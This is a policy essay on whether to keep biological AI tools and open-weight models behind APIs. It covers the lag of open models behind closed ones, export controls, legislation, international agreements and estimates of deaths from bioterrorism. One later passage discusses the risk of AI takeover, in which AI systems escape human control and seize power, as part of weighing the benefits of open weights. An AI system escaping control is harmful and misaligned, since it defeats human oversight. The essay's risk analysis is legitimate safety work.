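Rivera, writing for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American organisation, concluded that managed access was not the right control for the biological tools of 2025. Governments had not defined the threats well enough for developers to know which tools to restrict or whom to keep out. Rivera thought that until they did, restrictions would probably hinder legitimate science more than they improved security. Restrictions would make it harder for users to fine-tune a model, connect it to other software or check its developer's claims.

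This is a strong argument against restricting biological tools in general, but a weaker one against the NTI framework, which leaves the lowest-risk tools completely open and expects few tools to reach the top two levels. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also sets aside many defensive and analytical tools and focuses on the tools that contribute most to design and engineering. RAND's survey, published in the same month as Rivera's paper, supplied part of what was missing by rating individual tools. It didn't show how an attacker would use them, so Rivera's request for detailed threat models still stands.

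Even the lower levels of NTI's framework would be burdensome. General models such as ESM-2 seem to fit its description of low risk, so anyone who wanted the weights would have to register. The licence would allow sharing only with other identified users, so the groups behind the 58 models built on ESM-2 might each have had to check their own users. That is a lot of administration for a risk that the framework classes as low. Introducing controls at the top two levels first would avoid most of it.

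Rivera accepts that better tools may soon justify managed access. Some protein designers argue that a design is not a hazard until someone makes it, and that finding one that works still takes a lot of laboratory testing. Rivera replies that better tools will reduce the testing needed, and that it is safer to catch a threat at the design stage. The tools have improved quickly. Researchers have already used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked.

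Rivera would define the threats first and then fund the computers for hosting restricted models. It would be better to do both at once, because a high-risk tool published while officials are still working on definitions will stay public. Shared computers would be useful even if very few tools needed restricting, since scientists without their own hardware could use them to run the harmless ones.

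## Can restrictions work when other countries release their weights?

An American law could keep a high-risk biological tool on a national laboratory's computers, but it couldn't stop a university in another country from publishing a similar one. Similarly, if one country's developers keep their language models' weights closed while developers elsewhere publish comparable models, an attacker can download a foreign model. The restriction then delays access only until the foreign model is released.

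The objection is especially strong against a rule that covers only the United States. At the start of December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, so forbidding Amazon to publish Ergo would not have changed which model was the most capable one anyone could download. Today's delay comes mainly from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keeping their best models behind APIs, which no law requires. A law would protect that delay if one of them changed its strategy, or if a newcomer wanted to publish a model ahead of all the Chinese ones.

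### How far behind open models are

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about three to eight months, partly because they measure different abilities. Most come from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their method is roughly to test an open model, find the earlier closed model that performs about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

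CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model, released in June, as comparable to GPT-5.2, from the previous December, in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking. CAISI had earlier estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The British estimates, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), cover only hacking, as does the estimate from the research group Epoch AI, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

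| Source | Open model | Ability measured | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | 5 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 3 months |

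The five-month figure is the time between the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June and the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in November. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models have caught up somewhat in hacking. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited a similar longer-term estimate from Epoch AI that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023.

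Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind closed ones. AISI found in December that the gap had broadly held but that openly available models had become better at hacking. In June, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are (CNAS, 2026). If open models trail closed ones by six months, they will be able to design a dangerous virus six months after closed models can.

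None of these estimates measures biology, and AISI warns that its results don't carry over to other abilities. In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, the gap with closed models depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level science questions, against 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, against 80.1% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Open models seem to be nearly level with closed ones on knowledge and well behind on long practical tasks, although an easy test can hide real differences because every good model scores near the top.

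If biology follows the same pattern, a beginner who wants things explained would lose little by using an open model, while a scientist who wants an agent to run a long research project would lose more. This is a guess, because hardly anyone has published the measurements needed to check it.

### The missing test of Chinese models in biology

No government appears to have published a test of how much a leading Chinese open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI released five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to an article in Just Security. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software, scientific knowledge and mathematics. Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, but only for hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

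CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave. It didn't check accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure just as a correct one would. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals in place. A more useful test would remove them first and then measure what the model knows, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

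OpenAI's own comparison with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking is the closest public equivalent of such a test, but all three models are long out of date. Governments may have better unpublished evidence. They have good reason to keep the questions and answers secret, but CAISI could still say which American model a Chinese one resembles in biology, as it already does for hacking. Officials would then know roughly how much time they have.

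### What a few months could be worth

An attacker can wait for an open model to catch up, so a delay helps only if defences improve in the meantime. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and a foreign open model matches it in July. If a defence comes into force in November, people are exposed to an uncontrolled model without that defence for four months. They would have been exposed for ten months if the first developer had published its weights in January, so the delay cuts their exposure by 60%. If the defence takes five years to build, the same six-month delay cuts exposure by only 10%.

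A short delay helps most when a defence is nearly ready. Updating the software that screens DNA orders might take weeks or months, so DNA suppliers could probably gain the most. The new American screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, and holding back a dangerous model for part of that year could mean that more suppliers are ready by the time it becomes widely available. Developing vaccines, building factories and preparing hospitals take much longer, so a few months would help little unless the closed model itself sped up the work.

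AISI treats the lag between closed and open models in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare, provided they have access to the best closed models. Access matters in biology too. If an open model had matched GPT-Rosalind within six months, a foreign public health laboratory, which had to wait five months for access, would have had a one-month head start over everyone else, including attackers. For the delay to protect people, governments would need to get defenders in many countries vetted early and give them specific tasks.

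The length of the gap also depends partly on how well API providers guard their models. A rival can distill a closed model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers doing this through fraudulent accounts. If so, checking customers' identities could slow imitation as well as misuse. It's hard to say by how much, since Chinese developers also do much original work.

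### Export controls before and after publication

The US government can already use export controls, which Cremean (2026) defines as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Cremean traces the current system to the Export Control Reform Act. Export controls work best on things that are hard to copy, and US rules generally exclude information that is already public, so published weights are difficult to control this way. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that covered the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published ones. The Trump administration abandoned it four months later.

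On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models available only through an API, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody argues that the order was hard to sustain while people could get comparable abilities elsewhere.

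The episode is good evidence that a hosted model can be withdrawn quickly. The government could shut down two American models within days, but it had no similar way to shut down copies of GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published four days after the order.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only "at the right chokepoints". Computing hardware is a plausible chokepoint. Running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), so most people who want to use one have to rent computers. Governments could require companies that rent out large amounts of computing to know their customers. This would not limit the use of a small protein-design model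 that runs on a single chip.

Controls on chip sales act earlier, by making new models harder to train. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but they didn't stop DeepSeek from building highly competitive models with more efficient methods. But the controls may also make Chinese developers more likely to release their models' weights. Webster observes that a shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese startups to serve their users while training new models, which is one reason to publish the weights and let others run them.

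The US government could also try to make hosting websites remove dangerous models. One such site is run by Hugging Face, the American company from which CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2. But people would keep any copies they had already saved, and a removal order might be challenged on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech either way.

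Export controls on American open models have a more basic flaw, as another article in Just Security points out. Developers would have to check who downloads a model, which defeats the purpose of open release, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. Badly drafted controls can even harm biosecurity. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, a company might test its models less thoroughly if it needs a licence before a foreign colleague can see hazardous test results.

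Much of the argument over export controls is about keeping the United States ahead of China rather than about biosecurity. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that these controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, and a Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. Even if both are right, controls could still help biosecurity by giving DNA suppliers half a year to prepare.

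### Rules on release in Washington and Brussels

A Senate bill still in negotiation in September would go further than export controls. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, said they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

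The bill's text was not public at that point, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. The bill would apply to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. These companies already keep their best models closed, so the power to block a release would seldom affect open weights unless the final text also covered models somewhat behind the best. A threshold based on biological capability would suit the purpose better than a ranking, because it would cover any American model with the dangerous ability, including one a year behind the leaders.

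The European Union already has binding rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, such as preparing certain technical documents, unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce their serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties also apply to foreign developers that offer such models in the EU, so the largest Chinese open-weight models should be covered.

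The Act doesn't require developers to keep such models closed. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can't recall copies that other people have saved. For open weights, the duty to reduce risks before release therefore matters most, and it is hardest to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in Europe. The Act also doesn't cover most specialised biological tools, because they are rarely general-purpose models. RFdiffusion, for example, took less than a forty-thousandth of the computing needed to reach the threshold.

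*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for Chinese models and all others alike. This is fairer than a rule based on nationality, and it would give governments the biological measurements they lack. But if a Chinese model failed the test, the rule would mainly stop law-abiding businesses from using it, since an attacker could still download it.

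### Congress wants more American open models

Congress is also trying to get more American models published. On 20 November, the House Select Committee on China announced the results of its joint investigation with the Homeland Security Committee (*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Over seven months, the committees had questioned companies including Airbnb and DoorDash about their use of Chinese open-weight models.

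They found that American businesses use these models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that much of this use is hard to track. They described open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They also rejected the assumption that Chinese models stay a safe six months behind, at least in critical areas such as cybersecurity. As evidence, they cited an American developer's report that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier.

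None of the committees' five main findings mentions biology. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The ban may protect government data but would have almost no effect on someone planning a biological attack. The recommendation to test Chinese models systematically is much more relevant, and biology would be an obvious place to start.

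The committees also want an American open-weight initiative. In September Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Such a programme makes commercial sense because companies that want a cheap model to run themselves often choose a Chinese one.

The effect on biosecurity of promoting American open-weight models depends on how capable those models are. A model that only equals the best Chinese open model adds little to what attackers can already get. One that surpasses it narrows the gap between open and closed models, so the government would be shortening the delay that an API-only rule is supposed to create. Promoting open models is compatible with such a rule if the American models are tested for biological risks before release, as the Manhattan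 Institute's safe-harbour proposal would require, or if their developers leave hazardous biology out of the training data.

### What might change Beijing's policy

The objection assumes that Chinese developers will keep publishing their weights. Webster thinks the Chinese government could certainly stop them, and concludes that it did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as settled policy. Webster points out that Xi also called for security and control in the same speech, and ended it by asking for better measures against losing control of AI. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

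China has benefited from open release, which has put Chinese technology into products around the world, helps startups attract investors and staff, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Webster doubts that the government would end open release for fear of dissidents, because it already monitors the domestic internet closely. Hacking against Chinese interests is more likely to prompt that change, but the best open models may not have seemed dangerous enough in the summer to raise that concern. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of 41 test tasks, whereas the best closed models averaged 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). K3.1 Pro has since closed much of that gap.

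*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought tighter rules might be imminent. Moonshot has since published the weights of two leading models, so the analysts were early, if not wrong. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction would weaken the strongest objection to American restrictions, that other countries release their weights anyway, even if Beijing imposed it for commercial reasons and not for biosecurity.

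The Chinese government may eventually worry more about AI being misused for biology than for hacking. A state can use a powerful hacking model against its rivals and defend its own networks, but a contagious virus would endanger its own population as much as theirs. Z.AI helped write a framework with red lines for biological threats, and it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model could be misused for hacking. So some Chinese developers seem willing to hold a model back. It is much less certain that they would do so if it put them at a disadvantage while a domestic rival released its weights.

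### Lone attackers, states and suppliers

Arms control relies on denial, which keeps the means of attack away from attackers, and deterrence, which persuades them that an attack would do them more harm than good. Denial might work against a lone attacker or a small group, who have few other sources of expertise. It can hardly work against a major state, which can employ virologists, train its own models and try to steal other people's. Fear of exposure and retaliation, or of an outbreak that spreads back home, is more likely to restrain such a state.

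Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, so keeping such a model behind an API might slow some smaller states down. But an API-only rule is mainly a policy against terrorists and criminals, and governments would have to deter states by other means.

Countries that want to deny weapons to others have often agreed on common rules for their exporters. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of more than 40 countries, keeps shared lists of pathogens, laboratory equipment and other items that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each member controls exports of those items under its own laws. Countries could coordinate rules for AI developers in a similar way. Leading models are so expensive to develop that only a few countries have companies that can release one, and those countries could agree on which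 biological tests a model must pass before a company publishes its weights.

The comparison with export controls on equipment fails if one supplier refuses to take part. Selling a fermenter to the wrong customer supplies only that customer, but publishing a dangerous model makes it permanently available to everyone. An agreement on open weights would therefore need to include nearly every country with a leading developer. China, which publishes the strongest open models, is not a member of the Australia Group, so adding model weights to the group's control lists would not be enough.

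China and the United States both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already requires its members to prevent the development of biological weapons on their territory. They could agree, without a new treaty, that this duty includes testing powerful biological models before anyone publishes them. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argues that the convention rests on an outdated assumption that weapons come mainly from states, and that it lacks money, verification and consequences for members that break it. A shared understanding under the convention could make testing before publication a norm, but probably couldn't enforce it.

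Goldsmith would rather start with practical cooperation between the United States and China, because neither gains if terrorists can use open biological models. The United States would improve its ability to detect biological threats, including by monitoring online forums for people working together on harmful models, and would be willing to exchange intelligence with China. The two countries would also seek common standards for screening laboratories' work on dangerous agents. Common standards seem more likely than intelligence sharing, which requires more trust because each side would worry about revealing its sources.

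Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI safety in the autumn. The two countries might be able to reach a narrow agreement about biology even if they can't reach a broader one. Each country could test its own developers' strongest models before release, tell the other which biological abilities it had tested for, and require API-only access for any model that failed.

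Countries could check compliance with an agreement to restrict open weights more easily than they can find a secret weapons laboratory, because anyone can download an open model and test it. But they would discover a violation only after the weights were public. To catch violations earlier, the agreement would have to give outside testers time with a model before its release, and Chinese and American companies would both have to trust those testers with their most valuable files.

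## How much risk would the proposed controls remove?

An international agreement to restrict open weights would be hard to negotiate and harder to enforce, so it helps to know roughly how many lives the controls might save. A few researchers have produced relevant figures. Two of these figures seem to differ by a factor of about a hundred, mostly because they use different death tolls for a single epidemic.

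### A survey of experts and forecasters

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, supposing that AI had reached certain levels of ability and that companies and governments had introduced certain controls. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

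The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also had to keep leading models closed and protect them against misuse, and DNA suppliers had to screen orders and customers. By these estimates, the controls would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk added by AI, or nearly nine-tenths.

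That scenario assumes far more help from AI than anyone has measured. In Active Site's trial, only about 5% of beginners with AI completed the core laboratory tasks. But the experts also considered a milder version, in which AI enabled one non-expert in ten to make the virus, and the controls also brought that risk back close to 0.3%.

The survey's most widely reported number came from a different scenario. The median expert thought the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Most respondents didn't expect this until after 2030, but SecureBio and FRI found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. TIME's headline was that current AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

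A later FRI survey gives a reason to doubt that the risk jumped to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people a very similar question some months after the o3 result, and the median answer was still 0.3%. The two surveys may have had mostly different respondents, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Still, experts may overestimate how much a future test result would alarm them.

### From probabilities to deaths

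Multiplying the chance of an epidemic by the number of people it would kill gives the expected deaths per year. An epidemic counted in the 2025 survey only if it killed more than 100,000 people, so a 0.3% chance implies at least 300 expected deaths a year. The same calculation gives at least 1,250 with the AI advance, and at least 400 with both the advance and the controls. The controls would therefore save at least 850 lives a year on average, assuming they don't change how deadly an epidemic is. That average would come from rare years in which the controls saved a very large number of people, and in most years they would save nobody.

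Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a much larger figure in 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The figure was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make biological weapons, the threshold for Anthropic's Level 3 protections. Greenblatt estimated that releasing the weights of such models would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed and well protected.

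This is more than 100 times the 850 from the survey, but 850 is a minimum and Greenblatt's figure is a best guess. Greenblatt was mainly thinking of pandemics like Covid-19, which killed around 30 million people by Greenblatt's count. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Righetti (2025) used a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths for an engineered epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The table applies all three numbers to the survey's forecasts.

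| Average deaths per epidemic | Baseline (0.3%) | AI advance (1.25%) | AI advance with controls (0.4%) | Lives saved by controls each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (survey minimum) | 300 | 1,250 | 400 | 850 |
| 2.5 million (Righetti) | 7,500 | 31,250 | 10,000 | 21,250 |
| 30 million (similar to Covid-19) | 90,000 | 375,000 | 120,000 | 255,000 |

If epidemics were as bad as Covid-19, the survey would imply a larger benefit than Greenblatt does. Greenblatt considers an epidemic less likely than the survey does, and thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of a Covid-like pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". They differ partly because FRI's scenario assumes a more helpful AI. Greenblatt's arithmetic is also imprecise. A 0.1% yearly chance of 30 million deaths comes to 30,000 a year, so a total of 100,000 requires either an increase of about 0.3% or pandemics worse than Covid-19.

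### How many people would try

Righetti's report covers only the risk from individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates how many people have different levels of training, what share of them could make the virus, and what share could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped. Righetti then multiplies these figures by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

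Righetti supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and also helps them plan an attack. This would raise the number of people worldwide who could do it from about 89,000 to nearly a million. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise less, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most newcomers are less likely to try than a trained biologist. Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so these figures imply roughly one attack every 130 years without the AI and one every 20 years with it.

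In Righetti's middle estimate, AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave a median of 8,000 with AI. Righetti's estimate rises to 50,000 if AI could also help people find new viruses capable of causing an epidemic.

The 12,000 is far below Greenblatt's 100,000 partly because it compares the middle values of two very wide ranges. With AI, Righetti's 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. A government should care about the average over that range, which the worst possibilities pull well above the middle. If the estimates follow a lognormal curve, a standard shape for quantities this lopsided, the average is nearly 60,000 deaths a year with AI and about 8,000 without it. That is an increase of roughly 50,000, half of Greenblatt's figure, and a twofold difference is small for estimates this uncertain.

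Both estimates depend heavily on how many people would try. Righetti assumes that each year about three in ten million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try, and a far smaller share of people with less training. If the true rates were ten times lower, the expected deaths would be about ten times lower too.

There are good reasons to suspect that the number is very small. Hummel (2026) writes in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that since 11 September 2001, terrorists have only experimented with crude weapons of this kind, which killed few people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to help extremists mainly with propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning.

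But past restraint may partly reflect how hard biological weapons are to make, and AI might make them easier. Righetti allows for this by assuming that the share of science graduates who would try would double once AI makes success more likely. Greenblatt accepts that there are few potential attackers but worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do in the United States.

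### Could open weights reduce other AI risks?

Greenblatt thinks releasing these models would do more harm than good if biological attacks were the only major risk. If a life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that publishing the weights benefits the economy that much more than offering the same model through an API.

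The danger of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power, changes the balance for Greenblatt. Open weights help outside researchers work on preventing takeover and help the public understand what AI can do. Greenblatt put the chance of takeover at roughly 30% and concluded that the benefit of reducing it even slightly would probably outweigh the deaths from biological attacks. Greenblatt did not recommend releasing the models, and called the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but advised people mainly worried about takeover not to campaign against release at this level of capability.

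This argument depends on how large the other risks are. Suppose dangerous models are openly available for five years and cause 500,000 expected deaths. Greenblatt expects takeover and other AI risks to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights would have to reduce those deaths by only 0.03% to offset the harm.

Other forecasters are less pessimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that, if AI advances rapidly, it will cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. If AI advances slowly, the chance was 1%. These forecasts imply at least 40 million expected deaths in the rapid case and 8 million in the slow one. If the true totals are near those minimums, open weights would have to reduce them by more than 1% and about 6%, respectively.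 A 6% reduction is a lot to expect from open weights alone, though it is easy to believe that outside research could reduce the danger by 0.03%. No one has measured the effect.

It is also unclear how much of this research needs the largest models. One critic of Greenblatt's argument said that outside safety researchers seemed to have made little use of DeepSeek's biggest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Small models become dangerous later than large ones, and removing virology from their training data has fewer drawbacks. Developers could therefore publish small models and keep the largest behind an API, with little loss to research. Greenblatt agreed that this was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models as the tools improved.

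Greenblatt also accepts that open weights would matter less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access. Greenblatt thinks open release probably becomes harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or help design new biological weapons.

### How laboratory results change the forecasts

Parry and colleagues asked respondents how different laboratory results would affect the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 caused by a deliberate or accidental release. An outbreak counted as major if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The earlier minimums don't strictly apply, because an outbreak could qualify through damage alone.

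Respondents' median forecast of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they assumed that a repeat of the trial found 25% of beginners succeeding with AI, against 5% with only the internet. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to only about double the risk. That is plausible, because better skills don't give anyone a motive, and some outbreaks would be accidents that don't involve beginners. When respondents assumed that half of the beginners succeeded, the forecast rose to 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier survey.

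The actual results moved opinion in the other direction. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning that AI had made little difference in the trial, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results.

Respondents disagreed widely around these medians. Before the results came out, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their estimates moved somewhat closer together in the second round, but by then they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the convergence may come from copying.

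### What the fall to 0.4% assumes

The 0.4% forecast in FRI's summary is for two packages of controls together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of closing model weights. The first package also combined two measures, requiring leading models to be closed and protecting them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The second required DNA suppliers in major economies to screen customers and orders.

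Combining closed weights with protection for hosted models was reasonable, since each is of little use without the other. But a government deciding on an API-only rule needs to know what that rule would add to its existing controls.

Suppose DNA screening and the controls on models would each remove two-thirds of the risk that AI adds. If they worked independently, together they would leave a ninth of that added risk, bringing the total to the survey's 0.4%. The controls on models would then cut the risk by about 0.63 percentage points without screening, but by only 0.21 points if screening were already in place. The total could also fall to 0.4% if screening accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Screening probably also reduces the risk from people who don't use AI, so some of the fall may have little to do with AI.

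The forecast also assumes that governments will adopt these rules and that companies will follow them, but neither is certain, especially abroad. If foreign models caught up after six months, an API-only rule in one country would prevent about half a year of the added deaths each time its developers' models reached a new level of danger. That would still be 50,000 expected deaths by Greenblatt's estimate, but fewer than 500 by the survey's minimum. If Greenblatt's estimate is anywhere near right, the case for the rule is strong.

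### Can anyone check the forecasts?

Respondents to the 2025 survey expected AI to match the virologists at least five years later than it did, while the later group greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. Neither mistake shows whether their forecasts of an epidemic are too high or too low, and experience is unlikely to settle it. A decade without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower forecast, because the chance of such a decade is 97% at a yearly risk of 0.3% and still 88% at 1.25%.

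Smaller attacks might provide evidence sooner. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major biological, chemical or cyber attack that AI helps terrorists carry out. Stephen Casper, a co-author who has also studied safeguards for open models, told Pazzanese in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that the attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

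Casper is probably right, but that expectation covers almost every model except well-protected closed ones, so it doesn't show that open weights are the greater danger. The centre also sets a low threshold for a major attack, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could meet that threshold and provide almost no evidence about biological risk. FRI's 2026 panel of forecasters thought a major AI-driven disaster was most likely to come from faults in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower.

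A more useful survey would hold DNA screening and the safeguards on hosted models fixed, and ask how much the risk changes when a developer publishes the weights. It could then ask the same question assuming a foreign developer publishes a similar model six months later.
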